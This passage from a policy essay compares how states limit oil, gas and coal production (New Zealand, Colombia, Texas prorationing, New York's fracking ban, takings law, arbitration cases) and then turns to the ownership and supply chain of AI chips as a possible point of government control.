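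Existing fields would have declined without the refusal, so it does not account for all of this decline. The refusal only prevents new fields from replacing them, and a new field takes almost 20 years on average to start producing. The IEA divides that time into about five years to find the field, eight to appraise and approve it, and six to build the infrastructure and start production.

Suppose a country produces 100,000 barrels a day from fields whose output falls by 5.6% a year. Its government is considering an exploration licence that would lead to a new field producing 20,000 barrels a day from year 19. In year 10, the country will produce about 56,000 barrels a day whether or not the government grants the licence. In year 20, it will produce about 32,000 without the licence and 52,000 with it.

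Much of the world's future oil will also come from deposits that a ban on exploration does not cover. About two-thirds of the conventional projects that companies and governments approved in recent years were expansions of existing fields. The IEA calculates that keeping world oil production at its current level until 2050 would take more than 45 million barrels a day from new conventional fields. Around 28 million of this could come from deposits that companies have discovered but do not yet have approval to develop, and only about 18 million would have to come from new discoveries. Even if every government stopped exploration, companies could still develop most of the new supply unless governments also refused to approve development.

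Shale is the exception to this slow timetable. If investment in shale and similar "tight" oil and gas stopped, production would fall by more than 35% within a year, because each well runs down quickly and companies must keep drilling new ones. A government that could refuse permits for new shale wells would therefore reduce production almost at once. But most shale production is in the United States, where private owners hold much of the oil and gas.

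Refusal may have less effect on world supply than on a country's own output, because other producers may replace the oil it withholds.

Energy security is also an argument against relying on decline. Without further investment, oil and gas production would fall by 65% over a decade in advanced economies, compared with 45% in the Middle East and Russia, so the remaining supply would be concentrated in fewer countries. A government that worries about depending on those countries has a reason to keep licensing at home, even if it would like the world to produce less.

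### What oil is worth to its owner

A government that refuses to license a profitable field also gives up income. Saudi Arabia earned about 757 billion riyals from oil in 2024, roughly 60% of government revenue. In Iraq the share is around 90%. Neither government could replace this money quickly, and both use it to pay public employees.

Norway has a more diverse economy, but its government still taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. If it refuses to license a field that would have earned 100 million kroner in taxable profit, the treasury loses 78 million and the companies lose 22 million. The state also owns shares in many fields directly, so its loss can be larger.

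Gas revenue helps explain why the Dutch government was slow to act on Groningen. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2023 that the state had earned about €363 billion from the field over its lifetime, while Shell and ExxonMobil had earned about €65 billion. As owner, the state was supposed to protect residents from a business that had funded a good part of its budget. The inquiry concluded that the government and the companies had systematically ignored the interests of people in Groningen.

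A government can also create this conflict while trying to move away from oil. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says Britain's new Energy Wealth Fund will invest tax revenue from North Sea oil and gas in renewable and low-carbon energy, starting with £2 billion. This is a sensible use of the money if the fields will produce anyway, but higher North Sea earnings will give the government more to spend on replacing oil and gas.

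The governments that have refused new licences mostly had little to lose. France had almost no oil, and Denmark's fields were ageing. Colombia is the main exception among the cases here, since oil is its largest export. Its refusal lasted only one presidential term.

### New Zealand's ban and its repeal

In April 2018 Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that New Zealand would grant no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. A law passed that November limited new petroleum exploration permits to onshore Taranaki, the centre of the country's oil and gas industry, on the west coast of the North Island (RNZ, *Petroleum law passes, with a last minute twist*, 2025). The 22 existing offshore exploration permits remained in force, so their holders could keep exploring and apply to produce whatever they found.

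New Zealand's gas supply then shrank, and in the winter of 2024 a shortage of gas and low lake levels at hydroelectric dams pushed wholesale electricity prices very high. The country could not make up the shortfall from abroad because it had no terminal for importing gas. Its gas reserves fell by 23% during 2025 to around 20 billion cubic metres, their lowest in more than 20 years, according to Reuters figures in *新西兰发放近海油气勘探许可* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

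The centre-right coalition that took office in November 2023 blamed the ban for supply constraints. Simon Watts, the climate minister, told Parliament that the ban had led directly to them and had "sent a chilling message to the investment community", according to RNZ's *Government's repeal of 2018 oil and gas exploration ban passes final reading* (2025).

The timing makes part of this argument doubtful. At the IEA's average pace, a permit issued in 2018 would produce its first gas in the late 2030s. A find near existing pipelines could produce gas sooner, but the missing permits alone are unlikely to have caused a shortage within six years. Watts's point about investors is more plausible. Companies may have spent less on their existing permits because they expected further demands from a government hostile to gas. If so, the ban reduced supply sooner than its legal terms alone would have,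 although this effect is hard to separate from the natural decline of old fields and from disappointing drilling.

Parliament passed the repeal on 31 July 2025 by 68 votes to 54, according to e-mc2.gr's *New Zealand government votes to bring back fossil fuel exploration*, and it became law on 5 August. Besides restoring the old rules, the repeal changed the purpose of the Crown Minerals Act from "manage" to "promote" and gave the minister the function of attracting permit applications, according to *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025 now law* (2025), a notice from the regulator, New Zealand Petroleum & Minerals. It also allowed new ways of allocating permits.

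The government also wanted to ease the industry's worries about the cost of closing old fields. A late amendment let ministers decide which former permit holders should be liable for decommissioning, according to *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025* from MBIE, the business ministry. This shifts some risk to the public, since the state may have to pay if the current owner cannot and ministers do not pursue a previous one.

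Investors have returned slowly. By July 2026 the regulator had accepted six applications for prospecting or exploration permits, according to the New Zealand Government's *New entrant seeks to expand exploration portfolio* (2026). The sixth came from Sunda Energy and covered about 645 square kilometres off northern Taranaki. The company proposed to start by studying the geology and reprocessing old seismic data, so any production is a long way off. On 29 July 2026 the government awarded a 12-year offshore exploration permit, the first new one since the repeal almost a year earlier (Schuler, *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*, 2026).

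Political uncertainty may explain some of the caution. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori promised in 2025 to restore the ban if they won power, and the coalition asked them not to, according to RNZ's *Coalition parties call for opposition not to re-ban oil and gas exploration* (2025). New Zealand normally holds an election every three years, so a company with a 12-year permit can expect about four elections before the permit expires. The coalition cannot guarantee investors that its successor will keep issuing permits.

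The ban was in force for less than seven years, about a third of the time a new field typically takes to start producing. If companies now explore the same areas, the ban will mostly have delayed production. It could still keep some gas in the ground if demand falls before new fields are ready.

### Colombia after Petro

Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, has pledged to revoke the country's ban on new exploration licences, according to *Colombia’s new president wants to revive oil and gas sector* (Perozo, 2026). At his inauguration on 7 August 2026, he said he believed in the energy transition but wanted it to rest on self-sufficiency, *Colombia’s new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (Grattan, 2026) reports. As recently as April, the previous government, under Gustavo Petro, had hosted an international summit in Santa Marta on moving away from fossil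 fuels.

On 25 September, seven weeks after his inauguration, Colombia's President De la Espriella announced that the government would "fully" reopen exploration and sign new contracts, including for fracking, according to MercoPress' *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026). His predecessor, Petro, had imposed the halt by declining to sign new contracts, so De la Espriella could end it by signing them. New Zealand's coalition took about 20 months to reopen exploration because it had to repeal a statute.

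In October the state hydrocarbons agency reserved 19,877,134 hectares for future exploration, an area about four-fifths the size of the United Kingdom. The reserved area covers 12 sedimentary basins, including the eastern plains and large areas offshore, according to Villamizar (2026) in *ANH reserva 19,8 millones de hectáreas para futura exploración de hidrocarburos*. In November, Becerra Silva (2026) reported in *ANH anunció estrategia para reactivar contratos y acelerar proyectos de petróleo* that the agency is also trying to revive existing contracts and speed up projects.

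Reopening an area does not guarantee that anyone will drill there. The agency says reviving drilling will take about $10 billion and calls the first quarter of 2027 the turning point (Lopez, 2026, *Colombia Plans a US$10B Oil and Gas Restart*). Companies will have to provide much of that money, and they know another president could stop awarding contracts again. At the IEA's average pace, fields that Petro declined to license between 2022 and 2026 would have started producing between about 2042 and 2046. If companies take up the same areas now, Petro's refusal will have delayed that oil by around four years.

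## Limits on privately owned oil and coal, and who must be compensated

The state owned Colombia's oil, so Petro could halt new exploration by declining to sign contracts. An American governor who did the same would stop much less drilling, since private owners hold most of the country's minerals and can lease them to any company. States require a permit for each well, but the agency must normally grant it if the plan meets safety and spacing rules. A government that wants less production from privately owned minerals has to restrict how the owners use their property, and it may have to compensate them.

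American states have imposed large limits on privately owned oil and gas. Texas held down the output of private wells for about forty years, and New York banned most shale gas drilling without compensating the landowners.

### Who owns American oil, gas and coal

An American landowner normally starts out owning the minerals under the land. The owner can sell either the minerals or the surface and keep the other, which splits the property into a mineral estate and a surface estate. The mineral owner can usually use as much of the surface as extraction reasonably requires, even if the surface owner objects.

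Pennsylvania law recognises a third property, the "support estate", which is the right to have the layers below hold up the surface. Coal companies acquired many of these rights long ago. In a case about western Pennsylvania, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that both sides agreed owners had separated the ownership of about 90% of the companies' coal from that of the surface between 1890 and 1920. The companies typically also held a promise that the surface owner would not claim damages if the ground sank.

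The federal government owns minerals too, mainly in the western states and offshore. Its land and waters supply roughly a quarter of American oil, a tenth of the gas and two-fifths of the coal. It can refuse to lease them, much as Norway can refuse a licence, but Congress can take that choice away. A 2025 budget law, for example, requires regular oil and gas lease sales. If a president stopped all new federal leasing, companies could still sign leases with private owners.

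### The rule of capture

Oil and gas move underground, so a well on one farm can drain oil from under the next. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, Pennsylvania's highest court dealt with this in 1875 by treating oil like wild game, which nobody owns until someone catches it. Under this "rule of capture", oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface on their own land.

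The rule rewards fast pumping. Gas or water pressure pushes oil towards the wells, and pumping too fast wastes that pressure and leaves more oil underground. Suppose two neighbours share a pool that would yield 100 barrels if both pumped slowly. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem.

| | Neighbour pumps slowly | Neighbour pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| You pump slowly | You get 50, neighbour gets 50 | You get 20, neighbour gets 60 |
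| You pump fast | You get 60, neighbour gets 20 | You get 35, neighbour gets 35 |

You get more by pumping fast, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour faces the same choice, so you both pump fast and lose 30 barrels between you. Real fields often had dozens of owners. According to Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, the result was a rush to drill, wild swings in price and a great deal of oil that nobody would recover.

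One remedy, called unitization, is to run the whole pool as a single business and share the proceeds, but many small producers resisted giving up control of their own wells. The main American remedy was prorationing, in which a government allocates maximum output among wells or fields, including privately owned ones.

### How Texas limited private wells

Oil companies first tried prorationing voluntarily. In 1927 William Farish, president of Humble Oil, proposed production limits in the Yates field in west Texas and offered to build a pipeline for operators who agreed. Several large companies stayed out, and a deal between competitors to restrict output risked breaking state antitrust law.

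The following year the Texas Railroad Commission, an elected body that had begun by regulating railways, issued its first compulsory order. The order capped the Hendrick field at 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of what the field could produce. Within a year the price had stabilised and the field's expected life had grown by 20 to 50%, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*.

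#### The glut of 1931

Drillers discovered the East Texas field in October 1930, and within a year it was producing over a million barrels a day. Crude that cost about 80 cents a barrel to produce sold for as little as two cents. Operators pumped even more to recover some of their money.

The Railroad Commission ordered production cuts, but operators went to court and kept pumping. An injunction blocked its April 1931 order. In July a federal court ruled in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission* that Texas law let the agency prevent physical waste, such as oil evaporating from open storage, but gave it no power to prop up the price. The agency's chairman complained that such cases could take six months to two years, during which operators "run their wells wide open".

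In August, Governor Ross Sterling declared martial law and sent 1,100 National Guard soldiers to shut the field, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. When it reopened in September, a new order limited production to 400,000 barrels a day for the field and 225 for each well. The price rose from two cents to 85 cents almost overnight.

Even with soldiers present, operators produced illegal "hot oil" above the limit and smuggled it out of the state. Many of the Railroad Commission's investigators took bribes to ignore it. In February 1932 a federal judge overturned the governor's use of martial law, and afterwards operators met inspectors with shotguns. Court injunctions suspended all 19 of the agency's prorationing orders that year, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

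By June 1932, 90% of East Texas operators wanted prorationing back. Most stood to gain from a higher price if their neighbours also obeyed the limits. In November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which let the Railroad Commission limit production to what the market would absorb. Sterling announced that nobody would now take oil or gas "without the consent of the state". The Act gave Texas something close to the control that a country has by default when it owns its oil.

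#### The monthly allowable

Once the system had settled down, the Railroad Commission repeated the same steps each month:

1. It estimated how much Texas crude buyers would want the following month, using refiners' stated plans and federal forecasts.
2. It set a total for the state, called the allowable. In a dispute that reached the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1941), this was 1.8 million barrels a day.
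3. It divided the total among the fields, and each field's share among its wells, using formulas that took account of factors such as depth and acreage.
4. It told operators what percentage of its normal maximum each well could produce.

A well with a maximum of 100 barrels a day could therefore produce only 30 barrels a day when the limit was 30 percent. At the low point in the 1960s, the limit was equivalent to running wells eight or nine days a month. Texas wells averaged about 15 barrels a day, although many could have produced hundreds or thousands, according to The Texas Observer (1982).

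The limits kept prices well above what a free market would have set, so drivers and other consumers paid more. They also encouraged a different kind of waste, as the industry drilled thousands of wells it did not need. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* describes how the Railroad Commission won over small producers with generous exceptions, including a minimum allowance for each well whatever its potential. An owner could therefore sell more oil by drilling another well and getting another allowance.

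#### The federal law against hot oil

Texas could not police oil that had left the state, because the US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. By May 1933, smuggling and injunctions had pushed the price back down to four cents, and saboteurs were blowing up pipelines. Congress included a ban on hot oil shipments in the National Industrial Recovery Act that year, but in January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it gave the president too much discretion.

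Congress replaced it the next month with the Connally Hot Oil Act. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Interstate Transportation of Petroleum Products*, bans shipping "contraband oil" (oil produced above a state's limit) out of that state. The federal government set no production limits of its own. The president can require shippers from a particular area to obtain a certificate showing that their oil is legal, and can suspend the ban if oil becomes too scarce.

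This meant officials could check oil at the pipelines, railways and ports it had to pass through, rather than watch thousands of wells. In the year to June 1936 the Interior Department issued about 6,000 certificates covering 222 million barrels, at a cost of about $222,000, or a tenth of a cent a barrel. By March 1937 the government had won 231 of the 248 cases brought under the Act and lost two, with 15 pending, according to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Interstate Shipment of Petroleum and Its Products* (1937). Congress then made the law permanent.

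#### Why the courts accepted the limits

The U.S. Supreme Court approved Oklahoma's similar system in *Champlin Refining Company v. Corporation Commission* (1932). Champlin owned a refinery, pipelines and hundreds of petrol stations, and could have used every barrel from its wells. The state limited its nine wells in the Oklahoma City field to about 6% of what they could produce and paid it no compensation.

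Champlin argued that it had a right to all the oil that flowed naturally from its wells. The Court answered that a landowner has no absolute title to oil still moving underground, but has a right to capture it, which the state may limit to prevent waste. If Champlin had pumped at full speed, its neighbours would have had to do the same to protect themselves, and much of the field's oil would have been lost.

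The court contrasted oil with coal and iron, which stay in place, so its ruling gives weaker support to limits on a resource that one owner cannot drain from another. The court also relied on a finding that Oklahoma had not set its limits to fix prices. According to *History of Proration*, a timeline in the files of New Mexico's oil regulator, the court considered any effect on price incidental. In Texas, however, producers supported the system in large part because of its effect on price.

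Judges still set some limits. In 1937 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Texas order that held gas wells below what their owners had already contracted to sell, because its main purpose was to make companies with pipelines buy gas from neighbours without pipelines. But from 1940 the Court told federal judges to defer to the Railroad Commission's expertise on how to divide a field's output, which ended much of the litigation.

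#### Full production in 1972

Texas supplied 35 to 45% of American oil until the 1970s, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, so its production limits could move the national price. The limits worked partly because the federal government restricted imports of cheaper foreign oil, which would otherwise have replaced the oil Texas held back. The idle wells also gave the country a reserve. During the Middle East crisis of 1967, the Railroad Commission raised the limit to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day.

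American demand then caught up with what the wells could produce. On 16 March 1972 the agency set the allowable at 100%, so the limit no longer restrained most wells. When Arab exporters imposed an embargo in October 1973, Texas for the first time had no spare oil to make up a world shortage, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Railroad Commission Milestones*. Influence over the price passed to OPEC, whose founders had studied the Texas system.

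The law stayed in force. The Railroad Commission cut the allowable to 99% in November 1976, mainly to send Washington a message about energy policy, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. In March 2020, as demand collapsed in the pandemic, two producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked for a real cut. The agency dismissed the request on 5 May, Baker McKenzie (2020) reports. Norway was ordering cuts at about the same time. Both governments had the legal power to order cuts, so ownership does not explain why only Norway did.

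### New York's ban on fracking

Texas limited private production mainly to help producers, but New York imposed a limit that the industry opposed. The Marcellus Shale, one of the world's largest gas deposits, extends from Pennsylvania into southern New York, and much of the gas lies under private farms. Companies reach it by high-volume fracking, pumping large amounts of water, sand and chemicals underground to crack the rock. New York defines fracking as high-volume when a well uses at least 300,000 gallons.

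The state had stopped processing these permits in 2008 while it studied the risks. In December 2014 its health department concluded that it could not be confident the technique was safe, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban. The environmental regulator made the ban official in June 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020. Owners kept their minerals and could still drill conventional wells, but few of those would be worth drilling in the Marcellus.

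Courts have dismissed claims for compensation without deciding whether the ban was a taking. A group of landowners and the bankruptcy trustee of Norse Energy, a company that had leased land for drilling, sued over the long delay before the ban. A state court dismissed their cases in 2014 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. David and Colleen Morabito, who owned land over the shale, later argued in federal court that the ban had taken their property. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2020 because states are generally immune from such claims in federal court when their own courts offer a remedy.

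Drilling companies also lost their leases. Several argued that the moratorium was an event beyond their control and should extend the lease terms. New York's highest court disagreed in 2015, so the leases expired. Landowners could then sign new ones, but hardly any companies wanted them because of the ban.

New York's ban prevented fracking in the state, but Pennsylvania allowed it in the same rock formation and became the second-largest gas-producing state. New Yorkers still burn a good deal of gas from Pennsylvania.

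### When American law requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A state that seizes a field to build a road clearly has to pay for it. Less obviously, a regulation can be so burdensome that the government must compensate the owner as if it had taken the property. This is called a regulatory taking.

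The idea comes from a coal case. The Pennsylvania Coal Company had sold the surface of some land but kept the coal and the right to remove all of it. The buyers accepted the risk that the ground might sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which prohibited mining hard coal in a way that made homes, streets or public buildings subside. The Mahons, who owned a house on such land, used the Act to try to stop the company from mining under it.

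The company's lawyers argued that the Mahons had bought their lot cheaply by giving up the right of support, and that the legislature was now giving them that right for nothing. The company won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every loss in property value a law caused. But he held that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, as Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) recounts. The Kohler Act went too far because it made mining very valuable coal commercially impracticable.

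#### The opposite result in Keystone

Pennsylvania passed another subsidence law in 1966, this time for soft coal. Regulators generally required companies to leave half the coal under protected homes, public buildings and cemeteries. Mining companies sued, relying heavily on *Mahon*, but lost five to four in *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987).

The first of the majority's two reasons for the different result was the law's purpose. The Kohler Act generally did not apply where the coal company also owned the surface, so the Court inferred that it was meant to help particular homeowners. The 1966 law protected public safety, water supplies and the local tax base. This distinction is not entirely convincing, since the Kohler Act also had a preamble about protecting lives, which the company's lawyers had mocked as a disguise.

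The other reason, the size of the loss, is more persuasive. The 1966 law made the companies leave 27 million tons in the ground, less than 2% of their coal. The companies did not show that it had made any mine unprofitable. Their case was harder because they had challenged the law as a whole before proving a loss at a specific site.

The size of the loss depends on what the Court compares it with. If the companies could never mine the 27 million tons, they lost 100% of the value of that coal, but those tons were at most 2% of all their coal, which totaled at least 1,350 million tons. The majority compared the loss with the total and also refused to treat the support estate as a separate property. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the 27 million tons were an identifiable piece of property that the state had completely destroyed.

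#### The test courts now apply

Most cases now turn on a test from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owner could still run the station profitably. Courts weigh:

- how much the regulation reduces the value of the property as a whole;
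- how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably based an investment;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical seizure or a general rule for the public good.

Owners usually lose under this test, but they can get compensation much more easily for two kinds of restriction. One is a permanent physical occupation, however small. The other is a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. The Court set out this second rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which a state law stopped a man from building on two beachfront lots that had cost him $975,000.

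A limit on fossil fuels may or may not require compensation. A cap that slows production, as in Texas, is unlikely to require it, because the owner can still sell the oil later. A permanent ban on mining coal would give a company that owned only the coal a strong claim under *Lucas*, because the company would be left with almost nothing. A farmer in New York has a weaker claim, because the land still has value for farming, housing or timber.

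### Claims from companies that already had licences

A state that owns the resource may still owe compensation to companies once it has issued them licences. Many investment treaties also let foreign companies take a government to international arbitration instead of its national courts. Tribunals do not have to follow each other's decisions, and their rulings in oil cases have differed widely.

#### Rockhopper v. Italy

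In 2014 Rockhopper, a British company, paid about €36 million for the companies that held an exploration permit for Ombrina Mare, an oil and gas field off Italy's Adriatic coast, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A. v. Italian Republic*. An application to start production had been pending since 2008. At the end of 2015 Italy banned new oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the coast, and then refused the production concession.

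Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Italy had left the treaty, but it protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. In August 2022 the tribunal ruled that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation. It awarded €184 million in damages and about €6.7 million for decommissioning, plus interest, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*. The award was more than five times what Rockhopper had paid, because the tribunal based it on the future profits from a field that had never produced commercially.

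The award counts against the idea that a government is free to refuse production until it grants a production licence. The tribunal decided that Rockhopper had already acquired a right to the concession, because it had made a discovery and the project had passed its environmental assessment. In Norway, by contrast, companies can see in advance from the law which approvals the state may still refuse.

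On 2 June 2025 a review committee annulled the whole award. One of the three arbitrators, Charles Poncet, had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings against him in Italy, so the tribunal was not properly constituted. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* reports that the committee was unanimous. The committee did not find that Italy had been right to refuse, and the rules allow a company to resubmit an annulled claim to a new tribunal. Rockhopper had sold part of its interest in the award, and a later payment under that deal fell to zero, according to KeyFacts Energy's *Rockhopper Announces Unsuccessful Arbitration Annulment Outcome* (2025). Rockhopper had also bought insurance against annulment.

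#### Lone Pine v. Canada

In 2011 Quebec cancelled all oil and gas licences under the St Lawrence River without compensation. Lone Pine, a Delaware company with an interest in one of them, brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement and eventually sought about C$119 million.

The tribunal rejected the claim in November 2022, three months after the Rockhopper award. It accepted that Quebec had acted in good faith to protect the river, and that such a general measure was a legitimate use of public power, even though it destroyed the value of the licence. Unlike Rockhopper, Lone Pine was still exploring and had not shown that it had a working project. But the two tribunals applied different treaties to different facts, and a government planning a similar ban could not have predicted either result with much confidence.

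#### Quebec's wider revocation

Quebec went much further in April 2022 with a law that prohibited oil and gas exploration and production throughout the province, revoked existing licences and made their holders close their wells. The law also required the government to set up a compensation programme, according to Publications du Québec, the province's official publisher.

The programme covers about 75% of the cost of closing wells and restoring sites. Other compensation is based only on work that companies did between October 2015 and October 2021, Natural Gas World reports. The government set aside C$100 million. According to Squatex, which lost licences, the industry said it had invested more than C$500 million.

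Utica Resources, another licence holder, asked a court to strike down the law or award it C$18 billion, which Utica Resources' *Bill 21* (2022) describes as the present value of the profits the company would have earned. The claim is 180 times the government's entire budget for compensation, mainly because the government is refunding part of what companies recently spent, while Utica wants the value of gas that nobody has produced. Quebec had previously been unwilling to allow fracking, and a court that awarded anything close to C$18 billion would have to assume that the province would otherwise have approved large-scale production.

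Quebec owns the oil and gas, but its petroleum law described the rights under a licence as "immovable real rights", a form of property similar to land. Utica Resources therefore has a serious legal argument that the province must pay full value for those rights, as it would for expropriating a house.

The companies persuaded Quebec's Superior Court to suspend parts of the law while their challenge continued, according to the law firm BCF. The Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2025. Another law firm, Fasken (2025), explains that courts must assume suspending a law would harm the public interest unless the challengers prove otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada then refused to hear the companies' appeal. These decisions let Quebec enforce the law in the meantime, but they did not settle how much it owes.

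### What state ownership adds

Regulation can limit private production about as tightly as state ownership can, though ownership makes a limit easier to introduce and defend. Texas held many private wells to a small fraction of their capacity, and New York banned one method of drilling.

Texas and Norway differ most in what companies can do during a dispute. When a court suspended a Texas order in 1931, operators opened their wells and kept producing throughout the litigation. If a court suspended a Norwegian refusal to license a field, the company still could not drill, because it would have no licence. Delay favours the owner over the regulator. A government that wanted to limit the chips and models behind frontier AI would start closer to Texas's position than to Norway's.

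A state that owns the minerals can also refuse extraction more cheaply, because it usually owes nothing for refusing a first licence. A state that restricts private minerals may owe nothing either, as in *Keystone*, but it might not find out until years after it passes the law. Even an unsuccessful claim costs money to fight, and a cautious minister may weaken a limit to avoid one. Quebec gave up much of this advantage when it issued licences, and it is now arguing with the holders about value much as it would with private owners.

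States that own their oil also tend to have better information about it, since they can make the companies they license hand over survey data. Regulators of privately owned oil had to build this knowledge from very little. In the late 1920s, Oklahoma's legislature provided no money for the officials who checked the state's wells, so the oil producers paid their salaries. The Texas Railroad Commission grew from 69 employees in 1930 to 566 in 1939, but it still needed federal certificates to catch oil its own inspectors had missed.

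## AI chips: who owns them and how governments control their supply

Although chips are mostly privately owned, they are easier to regulate than AI's other inputs because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The United States requires a licence to export the most advanced chips, but an American company doesn't need a licence to buy them for a data centre in Virginia.

### Who owns AI compute

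The private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Governments and universities ran many of the leading early machines, such as the American supercomputer Summit. Their total capacity has grown 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity has grown 2.7-fold a year.

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. These five are the largest hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres. All are headquartered in the United States, so the US government has jurisdiction over the owners of most of the world's AI chips.

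Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total performance. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed, but actual performance depends on the task.

#### How Epoch estimates ownership

No public register records who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership. It uses chipmakers' reported revenue to work out how many chips they sold, then divides these among buyers based on company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Where a number is uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median.

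This method leaves some gaps. Chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can appear in the figures months before anyone switches it on. The figures cover who owns the chips but not where they are, and a company may build data centres far from its headquarters. Outside investors own part of some data centres. A significant minority of chips are counted under "Other", which covers owners that Epoch doesn't list separately.

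Estimates of who owns AI chips can also contain large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total, from its count because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Later that month it began including chips smuggled into China.

The 80% and 71% figures come from different datasets, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The 80% is a share of the individual supercomputers Epoch has identified, and the 71% is a share of all the AI chips it believes companies have sold.

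#### Who uses the chips

Owning chips and training frontier models are often separate businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
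|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published the power capacity of its data centres over several years. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch used these figures to estimate the number of chips. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies use chips for many other purposes, and Google also rents them to customers.

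The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute in operation worldwide at roughly 16 million at that time, assuming chips enter service three months after they are sold. The five developers would have used about 38% of it. If chips take six months, the world total falls to around 12 million and the share rises to about half.

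Much of the rest probably runs smaller models and the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts on social media. A limit on all AI chips would therefore affect many businesses that have little to do with frontier AI.

### Four properties that make chips governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the influential case in 2024 that governments can control compute more easily than AI's other inputs. They pointed to four properties:

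- Detectability: training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, in data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily.
- Excludability: a supplier can keep a chip from someone, which is much harder to do with a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- A concentrated supply chain: very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

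Data centres are easier to detect than chips. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to miss, but a server containing eight H100s fits in the back of a van. Unlike an oil field, the chips in a data centre can also be moved.

Chipmakers have less control over who uses their chips once they sell them. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer, but a buyer can resell the chips or rent them out over the internet. A government that cares who uses the chips therefore needs conditions that still apply after the first sale.

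None of these properties gives a government authority over chips. They only make a limit easier to enforce once a law has created one.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin to produce light with a very short wavelength, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer.

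Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips and sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to be made. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. TSMC uses ASML's machines alongside etching, coating and inspection equipment, much of it American.

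The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. Only three main companies remain in the memory business: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC packages the processor and memory together, and other companies assemble the packaged chips into servers. A cloud company then installs them in a data centre.

| Step | Dominant firm | Home government |
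|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Processor manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | United States |

Several of these governments could badly disrupt chip production on their own, because a missing step stops the rest. But none of them controls the whole chain, and any government that disrupted production would harm one of its own most valuable companies.

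#### Companies already limit the supply

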